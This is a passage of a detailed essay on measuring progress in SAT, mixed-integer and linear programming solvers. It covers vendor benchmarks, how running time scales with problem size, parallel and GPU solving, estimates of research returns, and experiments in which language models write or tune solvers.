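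The columns are inconsistent. The totals are for models that take over 100 seconds to solve, so multiplying the total of 75 for version 10.0 by the next three speedups in the column for those models should give the total for version 13.0. The product is about 116, but Gurobi reported 92. The total then fell to 84 in Gurobi's *Unmatched Performance*, even though version 14.0 was supposed to be 26% faster than 13.0.

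The total probably fell from 92 to 84 because of how Gurobi calculates it. The company counts a model that a version cannot solve within 10,000 seconds as taking 100,000 seconds, so the result depends heavily on how many models version 1.1 fails to solve. For version 14.0, the company changed the set of models and moved to a newer processor with eight cores instead of four and four times the memory. The old version finishes more models on a better machine, which narrows the measured gap. The drop therefore doesn't show whether the solver got worse.

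Gurobi (2021) also tested ten versions on the same models and the same machine, which makes the comparison cleaner. The set excluded 1,581 models that no version could solve. Among the rest, the number unsolved after 10,000 seconds fell about tenfold, from 1,259 with version 1.1 to 122 with version 9.5. With the excluded models counted, the share solved rose from 50% to 70%.

Corrected in the same way, the later figures show that version 13.0 left 34% of its models unsolved and version 14.0 left 30%, the same share as version 9.5 five years earlier. The library grew by about half over those five years. Customers probably send in models that give them trouble, which would make the library harder as the solver improves, much like the SAT competition's formulas.

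Gains also differ by problem type. For linear programs, Gurobi reported speedups of only 2 to 4% in 2024 and 0.6% in 2025, then 23% in 2026. Its solver for mixed-integer problems with nonlinear constraints, a much newer part of the product, became about 2.5 times faster in 2025 and more than twice as fast again in 2026. Gurobi gets far more from a year's work on its newer problem types than on its oldest ones, as one would expect if the easier improvements come first.

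### Whether progress has slowed since 2020

Gurobi has improved more slowly than it used to, according to its seller's figures. The first four releases in the table average 11% a year on models that take over 1 second to solve and 18% on those that take over 100 seconds. Multiplying Bixby's speedups for 2009 to 2017 gives about 60% a year. Different models and averaging methods could explain part of that gap, but it is large enough that some slowdown seems likely. The slowdown probably began before 2020, since a new solver has more easy improvements to make. The 26% for version 14.0 could be the start of a recovery or just one good year, like CPLEX's in 1998.

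One company's record also cannot show whether FICO Xpress, COPT or the open-source solvers HiGHS and SCIP improved at the same rate. Hans Mittelmann's independent benchmarks at Arizona State University compare the solvers with each other. Huang and colleagues report that some solvers from Chinese companies now rank among the top performers on his LP and MIP tests. The oldest of these, COPT, dates from 2019. New competitors can improve the virtual best solver even in years when the established ones gain little, and no single vendor's figures would reflect that.

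The SAT record since 2020 is too inconsistent to give a rate of progress, because how the recent winners rank in tests by Biere and colleagues depends on which year's formulas the tests use. Measuring the rate would require running the winners from 2020 to 2026 on formulas that none of their developers had seen.

The official SAT record may also start to understate progress. In 2026 the SAT Competition created separate categories for solvers that AI systems had written or tuned and barred those solvers from the regular prizes, so the official winner may no longer be the year's best solver.

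Researchers have also begun to try AI systems on hard MIP instances. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) describes experiments by the researcher Dmitry Rybin, who gave OpenAI's model five instances from MIPLIB. Rybin reports that the model proved the best known solutions optimal for three open instances, in 11, 20 and 34 minutes, though MIPLIB still listed all three as open in late November 2026. He also reports that it found a better solution and a tighter bound for a fourth instance in 150 minutes, and made no progress on the fifth. Gurobi 9.0 had found the best known solution to one of the three in 2019, after about 11 hours on 48 threads, but had not proved it optimal.

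The language model wrote a method for each instance, combining tree search, mathematical arguments and existing open-source tools. This resembles Wassermann's specialised approach to market split. Release figures leave out this kind of progress because they measure a single program on thousands of problems. The times in minutes are also not directly comparable with solver times, because they do not show how much computing the language model used.

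## How much larger a problem more computing can solve

To work out how much larger a problem a given speedup lets a solver handle, researchers time the solver on many random problems of each size and fit a curve to the typical times. Competition results and release notes don't show this relationship between speed and problem size.

### Running time fitted against size

Researchers can easily fit the wrong kind of curve to a solver's running times. *A Bootstrap Approach to Analysing the Scaling of Empirical Run-time Data* (Hoos, 2009) gives the example of Concorde, a leading exact solver for the travelling salesman problem. Concorde's developers plotted its running times and concluded that they grew exponentially. Hoos plotted the same times on axes where a power law such as n³ would give a straight line, and they looked about as straight as they had on the developers' plot.

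His remedy is to fit each candidate curve to the smaller problems only, predict the times for larger ones, and then run the solver on those to check the predictions. He gives competing curves the same number of adjustable parameters, because a curve with many parameters can fit almost anything. He uses median times so that a few runs that never finish don't distort the results.

Mu and Hoos (2015), in *On the Empirical Time Complexity of Random 3-SAT at the Phase Transition*, applied this method to random 3-SAT formulas. As the number of clauses per variable rises, random formulas go from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. The phase transition is the point, at about 4.27 clauses per variable, where half the formulas have a solution. Formulas near this point are standard hard test problems.

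One of the solvers was kcnfs, a descendant of DPLL. Its median time rose from 0.04 seconds on formulas with 200 variables to 27.6 seconds on formulas with 400. The best exponential fit was 0.0000605 × 1.03311ⁿ seconds, where n is the number of variables. The table compares the times that Mu and Hoos then measured with the predictions of that curve and of the best power law, in which time grows as n to the power 12.1.

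| Variables | Exponential curve | Power law | Measured median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 141 s | 114 s | 156 s |
| 500 | 716 s | 409 s | 751 s |
| 550 | 3,651 s | about 1,290 s | 3,896 s |

The exponential curve underestimates running time by 5 to 10%, while the power law underestimates it by a factor of three at 550 variables. With a base of 1.03311, a thousandfold speedup adds about 212 variables, so a solver that could handle 550 variables in about an hour would handle 762 in the same time. Given the statistical uncertainty in the base, the gain could be anywhere from about 202 to 224 variables. Mu and Hoos print a second curve for kcnfs, with a base of 1.03411, which implies a gain of 206 variables but fits their measurements less well.

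At the best proven worst-case base, 1.307, a thousandfold speedup allows only 26 extra variables. So these formulas are much easier than the worst case, even though researchers use them because they are hard. In both cases, however, a given speedup adds a fixed number of variables, whatever the size of the formula. Two other solvers of this type, march_hi and march_br, scaled slightly better than kcnfs, but a thousandfold speedup would still add only 213 to 221 variables.

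WalkSAT, a local search solver, by contrast needed a median time proportional to about n^3.19, where n is the number of variables. At 1,000 variables, the power law predicted a time between 0.23 and 0.56 seconds, and the exponential curve predicted between 1.2 and 4.2 seconds. The measured time was 0.385 seconds. A few tests with up to 5,000 variables also fitted the power law. If the power law holds, a thousandfold speedup lets WalkSAT solve problems with about 8.7 times as many variables in the same time.

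WalkSAT can find a solution but cannot prove that none exists, so its curve applies only to satisfiable formulas. This restriction does not explain the whole difference between WalkSAT and the complete solvers, because the complete solvers' times still grew exponentially, with nearly the same base, when Mu and Hoos ran them on satisfiable formulas alone. A user who needs only a solution to formulas of this kind can solve larger ones by switching to WalkSAT than through any realistic gain in computing speed.

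Solving times for the travelling salesman problem follow a third kind of curve. The solver Concorde combines branch and bound with cutting planes, much as MIP solvers do. Hoos took its median times on random points in a square from a joint study with Thomas Stützle, and fitted three curves to the times for 500 to 1,500 points. The best was 0.21 × 1.24194^√n seconds, where n is the number of points. For 3,000 points, twice the largest size in the fit, it predicted 29,958 seconds, and the measured median was 30,024. The exponential curve predicted 99,372 seconds and the power law 12,561.

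The match at 3,000 points was partly luck, since the same curve was 20% too high at 2,500. The median also doesn't show how long the hardest problems take. At 3,000 points, the median time was just over eight hours, but one of the hundred problems was still unsolved after several weeks.

On this curve, a thousandfold speedup adds about 32 to √n. That raises the size of problem that can be solved from 1,000 points to about 4,000, or from 3,000 to about 7,500. The relative gain shrinks as n grows, and at 100,000 points it would be 21%.

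| Solver and problem | Median time grows like | Size tested | Size after a thousandfold speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| kcnfs, random 3-SAT | 1.03311ⁿ | 550 variables | 762 |
| Concorde, shortest tour | 1.24194^√n | 3,000 points | about 7,500 |
| WalkSAT, satisfiable random 3-SAT | n^3.19 | 1,000 variables | about 8,700 |

Hoos and Stützle (2014), in *On the empirical scaling of run-time for finding optimal solutions*, conclude that some of the most widely studied types of travelling salesman problem are much easier than earlier theory and experiments suggested. Mu, Dubois-Lacoste and colleagues (2017), in *On the Empirical Scaling of Running Time for Finding Optimal Solutions*, used problems with up to 4,500 points, and Concorde solved all but a few of them. Two heuristic programs, LKH and EAX, scaled significantly better than Concorde at finding the shortest tour. Like WalkSAT, they give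 no proof, so they cannot show that a tour is the shortest.

### More cores in the 2026 competition

These curves assume that a speedup applies to every step of the search. Most of the extra computing today comes from extra cores, which speed up only the steps that can run at the same time. The 2026 SAT Competition had separate tracks for one core, one 32-core machine and a cloud system with 800 cores. SAtRes, the group that develops the parallel solver Mallob, reports the following results.

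| Solver | Cores | Time limit | Core-seconds per formula | Formulas solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| satsuma-iter+kissat | 1 | 5,000 s | 5,000 | 276 |
| mallob-quick | 32 | 1,000 s | 32,000 | 300 |
| mallob-quick | 800 | 200 s | 160,000 | 301 |

The first step multiplied the computing budget by 6.4 and added 24 formulas. The second multiplied it by five and added one.

The comparison makes sense only if the three tracks used the same formulas, which they probably did. The SAT Competition organisers announced a single script to compile the year's benchmark set, and in 2025 Codel and colleagues listed the sequential and parallel solvers under one set of 400 formulas. But the published track rules for 2026 leave this unclear.

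Even with identical formulas, the first step changes more than the number of cores. The sequential winner and Mallob are different solvers, although both use Kissat and the symmetry breaker Satsuma. Under the SAT Competition rules, sequential solvers had 32 gigabytes of memory and had to provide a checkable proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer. Parallel solvers ran on machines with 256 gigabytes and had to supply only the satisfying values for satisfiable formulas. Both rule differences favour the parallel solver, so some of the 24 extra formulas it solved may not be due to the additional cores. In 2025 the gap was smaller, with the sequential winner solving 327 formulas and the parallel winner 337.

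The second step makes the effect of extra computing easier to see because the solver hardly changed. In *Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026*, Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues (2026) describe entering the same configuration on one 32-core machine and on 100 eight-core cloud machines. But the cloud entry had only 200 seconds, a fifth of the time allowed on the single machine. Some work, such as reading a formula and running the first simplifications, takes about as long on 800 cores as on 32, so it uses up a larger share of the shorter limit.

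So we can infer little from the extra formula about what 800 cores could solve in 1,000 seconds. But the result does show that 25 times as many cores solved about as many formulas in a fifth of the time. By that measure, each core in the cloud system did about a fifth as much useful work per second as a core in the single machine.

### One parallel solver on 24 to 3,072 cores

A controlled test avoids most of these problems. In *MallobSat*, Schreiber and Sanders (2024) ran Mallob's SAT engine on the 400 formulas from the 2021 competition with a 300-second time limit, varying only the number of cores.

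| Cores | Core-seconds per formula | Satisfiable solved | Unsatisfiable solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 7,200 | 126 | 131 | 257 |
| 96 | 28,800 | 150 | 155 | 305 |
| 384 | 115,200 | 156 | 165 | 321 |
| 1,536 | 460,800 | 157 | 174 | 331 |
| 3,072 | 921,600 | 159 | 178 | 337 |

The first two doublings, from 24 to 96 cores, added 22 and 26 formulas to the number solved. The next five added 7, 9, 7, 3 and 6. Satisfiable formulas account for little of the later gain. Some of the slowdown comes from the test set, because the formulas still unsolved are the hardest of the 400, and some may be far too hard to solve even with many more cores.

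Dependencies between clauses also limit parallel search. Solvers on different cores exchange the clauses they learn, but no number of cores can derive a clause before the clauses it depends on. In the four-clause example of CDCL, one core could learn that a must be true while another learned that it must be false, but the contradiction can be derived only after both. In a real proof of unsatisfiability, chains of such dependent clauses can be very long.

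Schreiber and Sanders also gave a leading sequential solver 32 hours per formula, the same 115,200 core-seconds that their parallel solver used in five minutes on 384 cores. The sequential solver solved 331 formulas, ten more than the parallel one. The extra cores therefore shortened the wait but did not increase what a given amount of computing could solve. The sequential solver had solved only 154 formulas within five minutes, so the longer running time added 177. On old MIP solvers, by contrast, 12 times as much running time added only 14 instances.

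Harder formulas gain more from parallel search. Across all formulas that both the parallel and sequential solvers finished, 3,072 cores gave a geometric mean speedup of 44. On the 40 that took the sequential solver more than an hour, the arithmetic mean speedup was 419, about 14% of a perfect 3,072-fold speedup.

The way the cores cooperate matters at least as much as their number. In another test, Schreiber and Sanders ran identical copies of CaDiCaL on 768 cores. The copies solved 120 formulas without clause sharing and 323 with it. Giving them different settings raised the total without sharing to 223, but the total with sharing only to 324. HordeSat, whose design they had overhauled, solved 253 on the same number of cores using the sequential solver Lingeling. Their new design solved 284 with Lingeling and 324 with the newer CaDiCaL.

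These counts do not measure problem size, but a few of the formulas encode the same problem at different sizes. It is a variant of the pigeonhole problem in which four pigeons try to reach three holes by way of a growing number of resting places. The sequential solver took 672 seconds with 65 resting places, 2,145 with 80 and 3,710 with 90. From 65 to 90 places, time grew roughly as the number of places to the power 5.3. With 90 places, 3,072 cores gave a 638-fold speedup. If time kept growing at the same rate, that speedup would allow about 3.4 times as many places in the same time.

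Three formulas are too few to establish a curve, but a power law is plausible because the number of pigeons stays at four. The formula gets longer while its central contradiction stays the same. In the ordinary pigeonhole problem, the number of pigeons grows too, and plain CDCL takes exponential time.

### Record computations

The largest SAT computations use cube and conquer. A look-ahead solver first splits the problem into a very large number of parts, called cubes, by fixing the values of some variables. CDCL solvers then work on the cubes independently. Since the solvers need to communicate little, thousands of cores can share the work.

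The quality of the splits has a large effect on the total work. Suppose each split produces two parts, and each part takes a fraction f of the time the whole would have taken. After 20 rounds there are about a million parts, and the total work has changed by a factor of (2f)^20. The work grows almost sevenfold if f is 0.55 and shrinks to about an eighth if f is 0.45, a 55-fold difference. In the worst case, which Schreiber and Sanders, following earlier researchers, call a "bogus split", each part is as hard as the original, so every round doubles the work.

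Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this method in 2016 for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. The task is to divide the numbers from 1 to n into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In the formula, each number has a true/false variable that gives its group, and two clauses for each triple keep its three numbers from all being in the same group. The researchers showed that such a division is possible for n up to 7,824 but not for 7,825.

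The computation took about two days on 800 cores, or roughly 138 million core-seconds. That is almost 28,000 times the budget for one formula in the main track of the 2026 competition. Heule and his co-authors say that splitting rules designed for this problem made the run possible. Schreiber and Sanders also describe such rules as crucial and best tuned to each application. We can't tell from the total time alone how much the rules contributed to the success.

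No larger size remains to be solved, because a valid division of a longer list would also divide the numbers up to 7,825, which is impossible. Allowing a third group would be a different and much larger problem.

Schur numbers do come in successive sizes, one for each number of colours. The Schur number for k colours is the largest n for which the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured without giving a, b and a + b the same colour (a and b may be equal). With two colours it is 4. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue, because 1 + 1 = 2. Then 4 must be red, because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue, because 1 + 3 = 4. But 5 cannot be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5.

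The values for one to four colours are 1, 4, 13 and 44, and mathematicians had found the fourth by the 1960s. Half a century of faster machines and better solvers added one more value, when Heule established in 2018 that the number for five colours is 160. He again used cube and conquer, with a specially designed splitting rule. The search took about 14 core-years, three times as much computing as the Pythagorean triples problem. At that time, mathematicians knew only that the six-colour number lay between 536 and 1,836.

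For MIP, Yuji Shinano and colleagues reported in 2016 that they had solved 12 open MIPLIB instances with ParaSCIP, a parallel version of the open-source solver SCIP, on up to 80,000 cores of a supercomputer. ParaSCIP can start by running the whole problem on many cores with different settings. It then keeps the most promising search tree and divides its unexplored parts among the cores, so some of the computing is used to choose how to split the problem.

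The largest of these computations was for rmine10, a problem of planning the digging of an open-pit mine over several periods, with about 8,400 variables. It took 48 successive runs over about 75 days and used about 6,400 core-years. A smaller instance, rmine6, with about 1,100 variables, was already in the MIPLIB 2010 benchmark set, whose instances a good solver could finish in about an hour on an ordinary machine. Rmine10 has less than eight times as many variables as rmine6 but took at least a million times as much computing.

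That comparison somewhat exaggerates how much more computing a larger problem needs. SCIP is slower than the commercial solvers, and running on 80,000 cores wastes more computing than running on a few, so part of the million is due to the solver and the way it ran rather than to the larger mine.

### Graphics chips

Graphics chips can perform far more arithmetic per second than ordinary processors, but LP and MIP solvers made little use of them in 2020. The chips are fast when thousands of threads carry out the same instruction on neighbouring data. The standard LP methods spend much of their time solving systems of equations in which most coefficients are zero. Many steps in solving these systems depend on earlier ones, and the data are scattered in memory. Branch and bound also suits the chips poorly, because different parts of the search tree soon need different operations.

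First-order methods for LP avoid solving such systems. The best known is the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which a team at Google developed into a practical LP solver called PDLP in 2021. For the problem of minimising c·x subject to Ax = b and x ≥ 0, it keeps a trial solution x and a list of prices y, one for each constraint, and repeats two updates:

x_new = max(0, x − τ(c − Aᵀy))

y_new = y + σ(b − A(2x_new − x))

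Here τ and σ are step sizes. The first update increases a variable when its cost is below its value at the current prices, and the second raises the price of a constraint that x does not yet meet. The operations that take the most computation are multiplications by A and its transpose Aᵀ, which a graphics chip can do very quickly.

A buyer who needs one unit in total of two goods, costing 1 and 2 per unit, should buy only the first. Starting from zero with both step sizes at 0.5, both amounts stay at zero for three rounds while the price rises. The amount of the first good reaches 0.625 in the fifth round and 1 in the sixth, then overshoots and spirals in towards 1. The error shrinks by about 13% per round on average, so each further correct digit takes another 16 rounds. The error often shrinks far more slowly on real problems, so these methods usually stop at a lower accuracy than the standard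 ones.

Graphics chips can solve very large LPs much faster than ordinary processors. In 2023 Haihao Lu and Jinwen Yang released a version of PDLP for graphics chips whose average speed was close to that of a commercial solver at moderate accuracy. A later version written in C solved zib03, the LP with 29 million variables, in about 15 minutes on one chip. The best time on ordinary processors had been 16.5 hours, about 66 times as long, although the answers may differ in accuracy. On small LPs the standard methods are often still faster.

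MIP solvers benefit much less. After a branch, the new LP differs from the previous one by a single constraint, so the simplex method can usually repair the old solution in a few steps. First-order methods gain less from a good starting point. They also return approximate bounds, which a solver must correct before safely discarding part of the search. The chip therefore helps mainly with the first LP. If that LP takes half of the total time, solving it 66 times faster makes the whole run only about twice as fast.

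Graphics chips have proved more useful for finding good solutions early. Researchers at NVIDIA reported in 2025 that their heuristics, run on graphics chips, found feasible solutions for 221 instances of the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark, with an average gap of 22% in the objective. That gap shows how much work remains for branch and bound. The result measures the quality of solutions and doesn't give a speedup for solving a mixed-integer program to proven optimality.

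Kempke and Koch solved market split problems on a graphics chip, without linear programming. Their program lists combinations that satisfy one of the equations, and the chip checks them against the rest. It solves instances with 9 products and 80 retailers in less than 15 minutes, and with 10 products and 90 retailers in up to a day, well beyond the size at which Gurobi runs out of memory. Going from 80 to 90 retailers, with one more product, multiplied the time by roughly 100. At that rate, a thousandfold speedup would allow about 15 more retailers.

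### Where size adds and where it multiplies

In two of these cases, a thousandfold speedup adds a fixed amount to the solvable size, about 212 variables for complete solvers on random 3-SAT and about 15 retailers on market split. The step from four to five colours in the Schur problem looks similar if size is measured by the number of colours. It looks like multiplication if size is measured by the length of the list, which went from 44 to 160 in that step and has more than tripled with each added colour so far.

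More computing multiplies the solvable problem size for local search on satisfiable random formulas and, on much less evidence, for the pigeonhole variant with four pigeons. It does the same for linear programming, which has polynomial-time methods, until memory runs out. The travelling salesman problem is an intermediate case. Its solvable size more than doubles at 3,000 points, but the multiplier falls towards one as the problems grow.

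The mine-planning instances cannot be placed securely in either group. They come in only two sizes, so an exponential curve and a steep power law fit equally well, and the solvers and machines also differed. The results from the parallel competition cannot be placed in either group at all, because an additional solved formula may be larger or smaller than the previous ones, or differ in some other way.

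On the same satisfiable random 3-SAT formulas, a thousandfold speedup lets a complete solver handle a little over 200 more variables, while it lets WalkSAT handle almost nine times as many. How much more computing increases the solvable size therefore depends on the method and on whether the user needs a proof, as well as on the problem.

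## How much solver progress research effort has bought

Estimating the returns to research requires knowing how much work each gain in speed took, which speed records leave out. Better algorithms made MIP solvers about 22% faster a year between 2001 and 2020, which is a doubling every three and a half years. If the number of people improving them doubled at the same rate, each doubling of speed took a doubling of effort. If that number stayed flat, their work was far more productive. The quality of the work also matters, as does its timing, because much of the research behind a gain such as CPLEX's in 1998 can date from decades earlier.

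### The returns parameter

Growth economists relate progress to effort with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is a measure of efficiency, such as a solver's speed on fixed hardware, and I is the yearly research input, such as the number of researchers. The left side is the growth rate of A. The exponent β measures how much harder further progress becomes as A rises. The exponent λ measures how much extra people add when they work at the same time, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. θ is a constant. The returns to research are r = λ/β.

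When λ is 1, r is roughly the number of times output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Suppose r is 2 and a field has put in 100 researcher-years. Another 100 researcher-years double the total and make its solvers four times faster. The next fourfold gain takes 200 researcher-years, and the one after that takes 400. Ten researchers would need 10, 20 and 40 years for these three gains. If their number instead doubled every decade, each gain would take 10 years. If r were 0.5, each doubling of cumulative research would make solvers only 1.4 times faster.

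When input and output both grow steadily, r equals the growth rate of output divided by the growth rate of input. This ratio is easy to compute but can be badly wrong. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tested it on the chess program Stockfish, which has unusually good records. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year, while the number of tests its developers ran grew by 23%, giving a ratio of 2.4. Fitting the full equation to 255 data points gave an r of 0.83, about a third as much.

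### Estimates for SAT solvers and linear programming

For solvers, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for output, an average rate of progress over about two decades. For input, they counted the researchers who wrote papers listed in the OpenAlex database under Boolean satisfiability or linear programming. They began with a very broad 90% range for r, from 0.03 to 37.5, and used the single data point to narrow it. They did the same for two areas of AI. The last column of the table below is derived from their simple ratios.

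| Field | Efficiency doubles every | Median estimate of r | 90% range | Simple ratio | Implied doubling time of authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 | 8.3 years |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 | 9.5 years |
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 | 13 months |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 | 18 months |

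Efficiency doubled almost three times as fast in computer vision as in SAT solving, but the number of authors doubled nearly eight times as fast, so the estimated returns to research are lower in computer vision.

If the SAT figure is right, doubling all the research ever done on SAT would make solvers about 12 times faster. But the figure rests on a weak estimate of output. Erdil and colleagues based that estimate on the abstract of the time-leap paper by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, who concluded that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. Erdil and colleagues assumed that hardware speed had doubled every two years, or risen about 1,000-fold over two decades. But the time-leap experiment counted solved formulas and did not measure speedups. Koch and colleagues timed a similar pair of machines and found a hardware speedup of only about 20. If SAT algorithms also improved by a factor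 of 20 over 20 years, the simple ratio falls from 4.17 to about 1.8. Grace's software-only figure for 2007 to 2009, a gain of 15% a year, gives about 1.7.

The true figure could also be higher, because nobody knows how much faster new solvers are on formulas that the old ones could never finish.

The LP figure is better founded because it rests on the ninefold speedup that Koch and colleagues measured, but it depends heavily on the period. Bixby estimated that LP algorithms became 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004. If the number of authors had grown at the same rate in those years, the ratio would have been about 7. Erdil and colleagues give no estimate for MIP, but combining the 50-fold speedup from better MIP algorithms with the LP author count would give a ratio of about 2.7.

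The author counts are no more reliable. Many papers about linear programming probably apply it to practical problems without making solvers faster. Counting only the people who build leading solvers could give a quite different growth rate. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to this choice and that they lack the data to make it in a principled way. Even with 66 data points on productivity in the whole US economy, they could not reject the possibility that their measure of research input had no effect. They have only one data point per field, so they cannot run such a test for solvers.

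Epoch AI, the research group that produced the estimates, summarises the same work for a wider audience in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* It gives the most weight to the Stockfish figure because the Stockfish data are the best. It also says the evidence that r exceeds 1 is not statistically significant in any of the four fields in the table. That doesn't match the SAT result, whose whole 90% range is above 1. The caution is still reasonable, because the range doesn't account for uncertainty in the author count or the two-year doubling.

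Forecasters of AI progress have used these estimates, but later work has focused on AI software. The Effective Altruism Forum post *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* discusses estimates for three AI domains, including computer vision and reinforcement learning. The 2024 figures for SAT and LP appear to be the latest for solvers.

The choice of output measure matters even more than the choice of input. Erdil and colleagues note that it can be unclear whether to put a quantity, its logarithm or its exponential into the equation. Doubling the research gives 3.54 doublings of speed, or about a 12-fold speedup, which lets the solver kcnfs handle about 75 more variables in hard random 3-SAT formulas, for example 625 instead of 550. That is only about 0.18 doublings of solvable size, and the next doubling of research adds only another 75 variables. This assumes that research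 speeds up every step equally. An algorithm whose running time grows by a smaller factor with each added variable would do better.

### SATLUTION

AI systems that improve solvers offer another way to study research effort, because their developers can record every attempt and its cost. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system developed mainly at the chip company NVIDIA. SATLUTION started with the code of five solvers entered in the 2024 SAT Competition and revised that code over about 70 cycles.

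In each cycle, one language model studied the code and past results and planned a change, and another edited the code. The new version had to compile and run correctly on 115 easy formulas. It then had to solve a larger set while separate programs checked its solutions and proofs. If it passed, it ran on all 400 formulas from the 2024 competition. A cluster of 800 processor nodes finished each round in 5,000 seconds, the competition's time limit for a single formula.

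Yu and colleagues then tested the resulting solvers on the 2025 competition formulas, which SATLUTION had not used. Its three best versions solved 347, 345 and 344. On the same machines, the gold and silver medallists solved 334 and 331, slightly more than in the official competition. SATLUTION's lead of 13 formulas over the gold medallist is modest, but larger than the gap of three between the medallists. Both medallists had entered before the 2025 formulas were public. Reporting only the best few of many versions may overstate SATLUTION's performance somewhat.

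SATLUTION's PAR-2 on the 2024 formulas fell fastest in the first five to ten cycles, as the system made obvious improvements such as combining the strengths of the five original solvers. It began to beat the 2025 winner on these formulas only at around cycle 50, and was clearly ahead by cycle 70.

The system discarded eleven versions that crashed on some formulas, four that failed the correctness checks, and nine that were much slower than before. In an earlier trial of 20 cycles without written rules on how to proceed, seven versions failed and eight were significantly worse.

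The early gains are probably weak evidence about the returns to further work, because SATLUTION could merge useful ideas that five teams had already developed. After that, it had to find its own improvements, and progress slowed. Even then, most of the techniques that Yu and colleagues list are refinements of known ones. For example, the system learned to adjust, during a run, how much effort the solver spends shortening its clauses. More shortening helps with proofs of unsatisfiability but can slow the search for solutions. The changes were too entangled for Yu and colleagues to measure each one's contribution.

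People also did more of the work than "autonomous" suggests. Yu and colleagues report that the system often struggled without help. They stepped in to deal with crashes and wrong answers, and in the later stages they directed its higher-level strategy. They had also written the checking and evaluation programs. The curve therefore shows the returns to a joint effort, and it might have levelled off sooner without the later guidance.

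The language models cost about $1,900, and the 90,000 processor hours of testing would have cost between $9,000 and $13,500 at commercial rates. Running solvers therefore accounts for more than four-fifths of the total. The estimates of r rely on author counts, which omit this computing. Epoch AI similarly warns that software progress may depend on computing for experiments as well as on researchers' labour.

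The 2025 gold medallist, AE-Kissat-MAB, was developed using AI, so Yu and colleagues are only partly right to present their result as a victory over human-designed solvers. Its developers report in *A Self-Optimizing Framework for SAT Solvers* that one language model analysed strategies, another proposed new ones, and a third wrote the code. They started from Kissat, which had taken years of expert work.

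### Changing a few rules or writing a whole solver

*AutoSAT*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, gave language models the much smaller task of rewriting selected rules of thumb inside an existing CDCL solver, such as when to restart. Sun and colleagues report that the result beat MiniSat, including versions with tuned settings, on 12 of 19 datasets, but beat Kissat and its tuned versions on only four. MiniSat dates from the 2000s and Kissat is a recent champion, so the comparison suggests that automated changes to a few rules recover much of what later developers found but seldom improve on it.

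By September 2026, a language model could write a complete CDCL solver from scratch, which Sun and colleagues had considered impractical. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote new solvers for 189 families of competition formulas. The formulas in each family have a common origin, such as one type of circuit check. The model saw 80% of the formulas in a family and could submit up to ten versions for testing. Green and colleagues measured the results on the remaining 20%.

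The baseline for each family was whichever overall competition winner from 2023 to 2026 did best on that family's training formulas. The new solvers did better than the baseline on 121 of the 189 families. Their PAR-2 scores were 12 times lower by the geometric mean, or five times lower with the time to check answers included. A run cost $37 on average and took an hour and a half.

The gains came from giving up generality. In one family of problems, the task is to determine whether rooks can fit on a chessboard under certain rules. The specialised solver detects the chessboard in the formula and proves by counting that there are too many rooks for the rows. Like Wassermann's program for market split, it does well because its method suits one problem. Experts have long been able to write such programs, but few users had a problem important enough to justify paying for one.

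Green and colleagues examined the solvers' code and found known techniques combined with careful engineering, but no new algorithms. The solvers could also fail on formulas that differed slightly from those the model had seen. In one family, the test set contained a formula with renamed variables and reordered clauses, while the training set had none like it. The specialised solver scored 10,000 times worse than the general solver on that test set, but 14 times better when that formula was excluded.

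The cost records give a rough estimate of about 0.76 doublings of performance for each doubling of spending within a run. The first version the model submitted cost about $11 on average and beat the general solvers by a factor of 1.71. By the end, spending had reached $37 and the factor had risen to 4.40. This estimate may be partly specific to the experiment, because the time limit caps the measured gains and the results depended much more on the family than on the run's cost.

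A general-purpose solver built from over a hundred early versions of these specialists won what Green and colleagues call the SAT track of the 2026 competition. They probably mean a ranking on satisfiable formulas, since KIT lists satsuma-iter+kissat as the main track winner. The organisers also ranked AI-written solvers separately that year. Building a solver this way suits a competition that uses familiar types of formula, so the win is weaker evidence of how the solver would do on a new type.

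Green and colleagues got mixed results when they put specialised solvers into five real systems, including tools for checking circuits and programs. The specialised solvers beat the systems' own solvers on new inputs in two systems, both for circuit-checking tasks. Two of the program-checking tools use incremental solving, which the specialised solvers did not support, and some package managers have faster methods than SAT.

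Language models have also written solvers for related problems. SMT solvers extend SAT solving to formulas that contain other elements, such as arithmetic. *LLM2SMT* (Janota and Olšák, 2026) describes a complete SMT solver, with no human-written code, that was competitive on standard benchmarks, although the model could not make it produce full proofs for every unsatisfiable instance. Six months later, *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) reported that an AI-written solver for linear arithmetic, developed in about a month, outperformed OpenSMT, the winner of that year's competition in its category. For MaxSAT, the task of satisfying as many clauses as possible, *Can LLMs Build a MaxSAT Solver from Papers?* (2026) concludes that language models can already turn research papers into solver code, but that trust and autonomy remain problems.

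In integer programming, most of this work changes parts of an existing solver. *MILP-Evo* (2026) uses a language model to write rules for choosing cutting planes and branching variables, runs them in the open-source solver SCIP, and keeps those that perform best. *LLM4Branch* (2026) and *Evo-B&B* (2026) similarly search for better branching rules, and *Evo-B&B* also searches for rules for choosing which part of the tree to examine next. Writing a competitive MIP solver from scratch is a larger task than writing a SAT solver for one family of instances, because a MIP solver also needs a fast and numerically reliable LP code, presolving and many kinds of cuts.

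### A search through 414 solver designs

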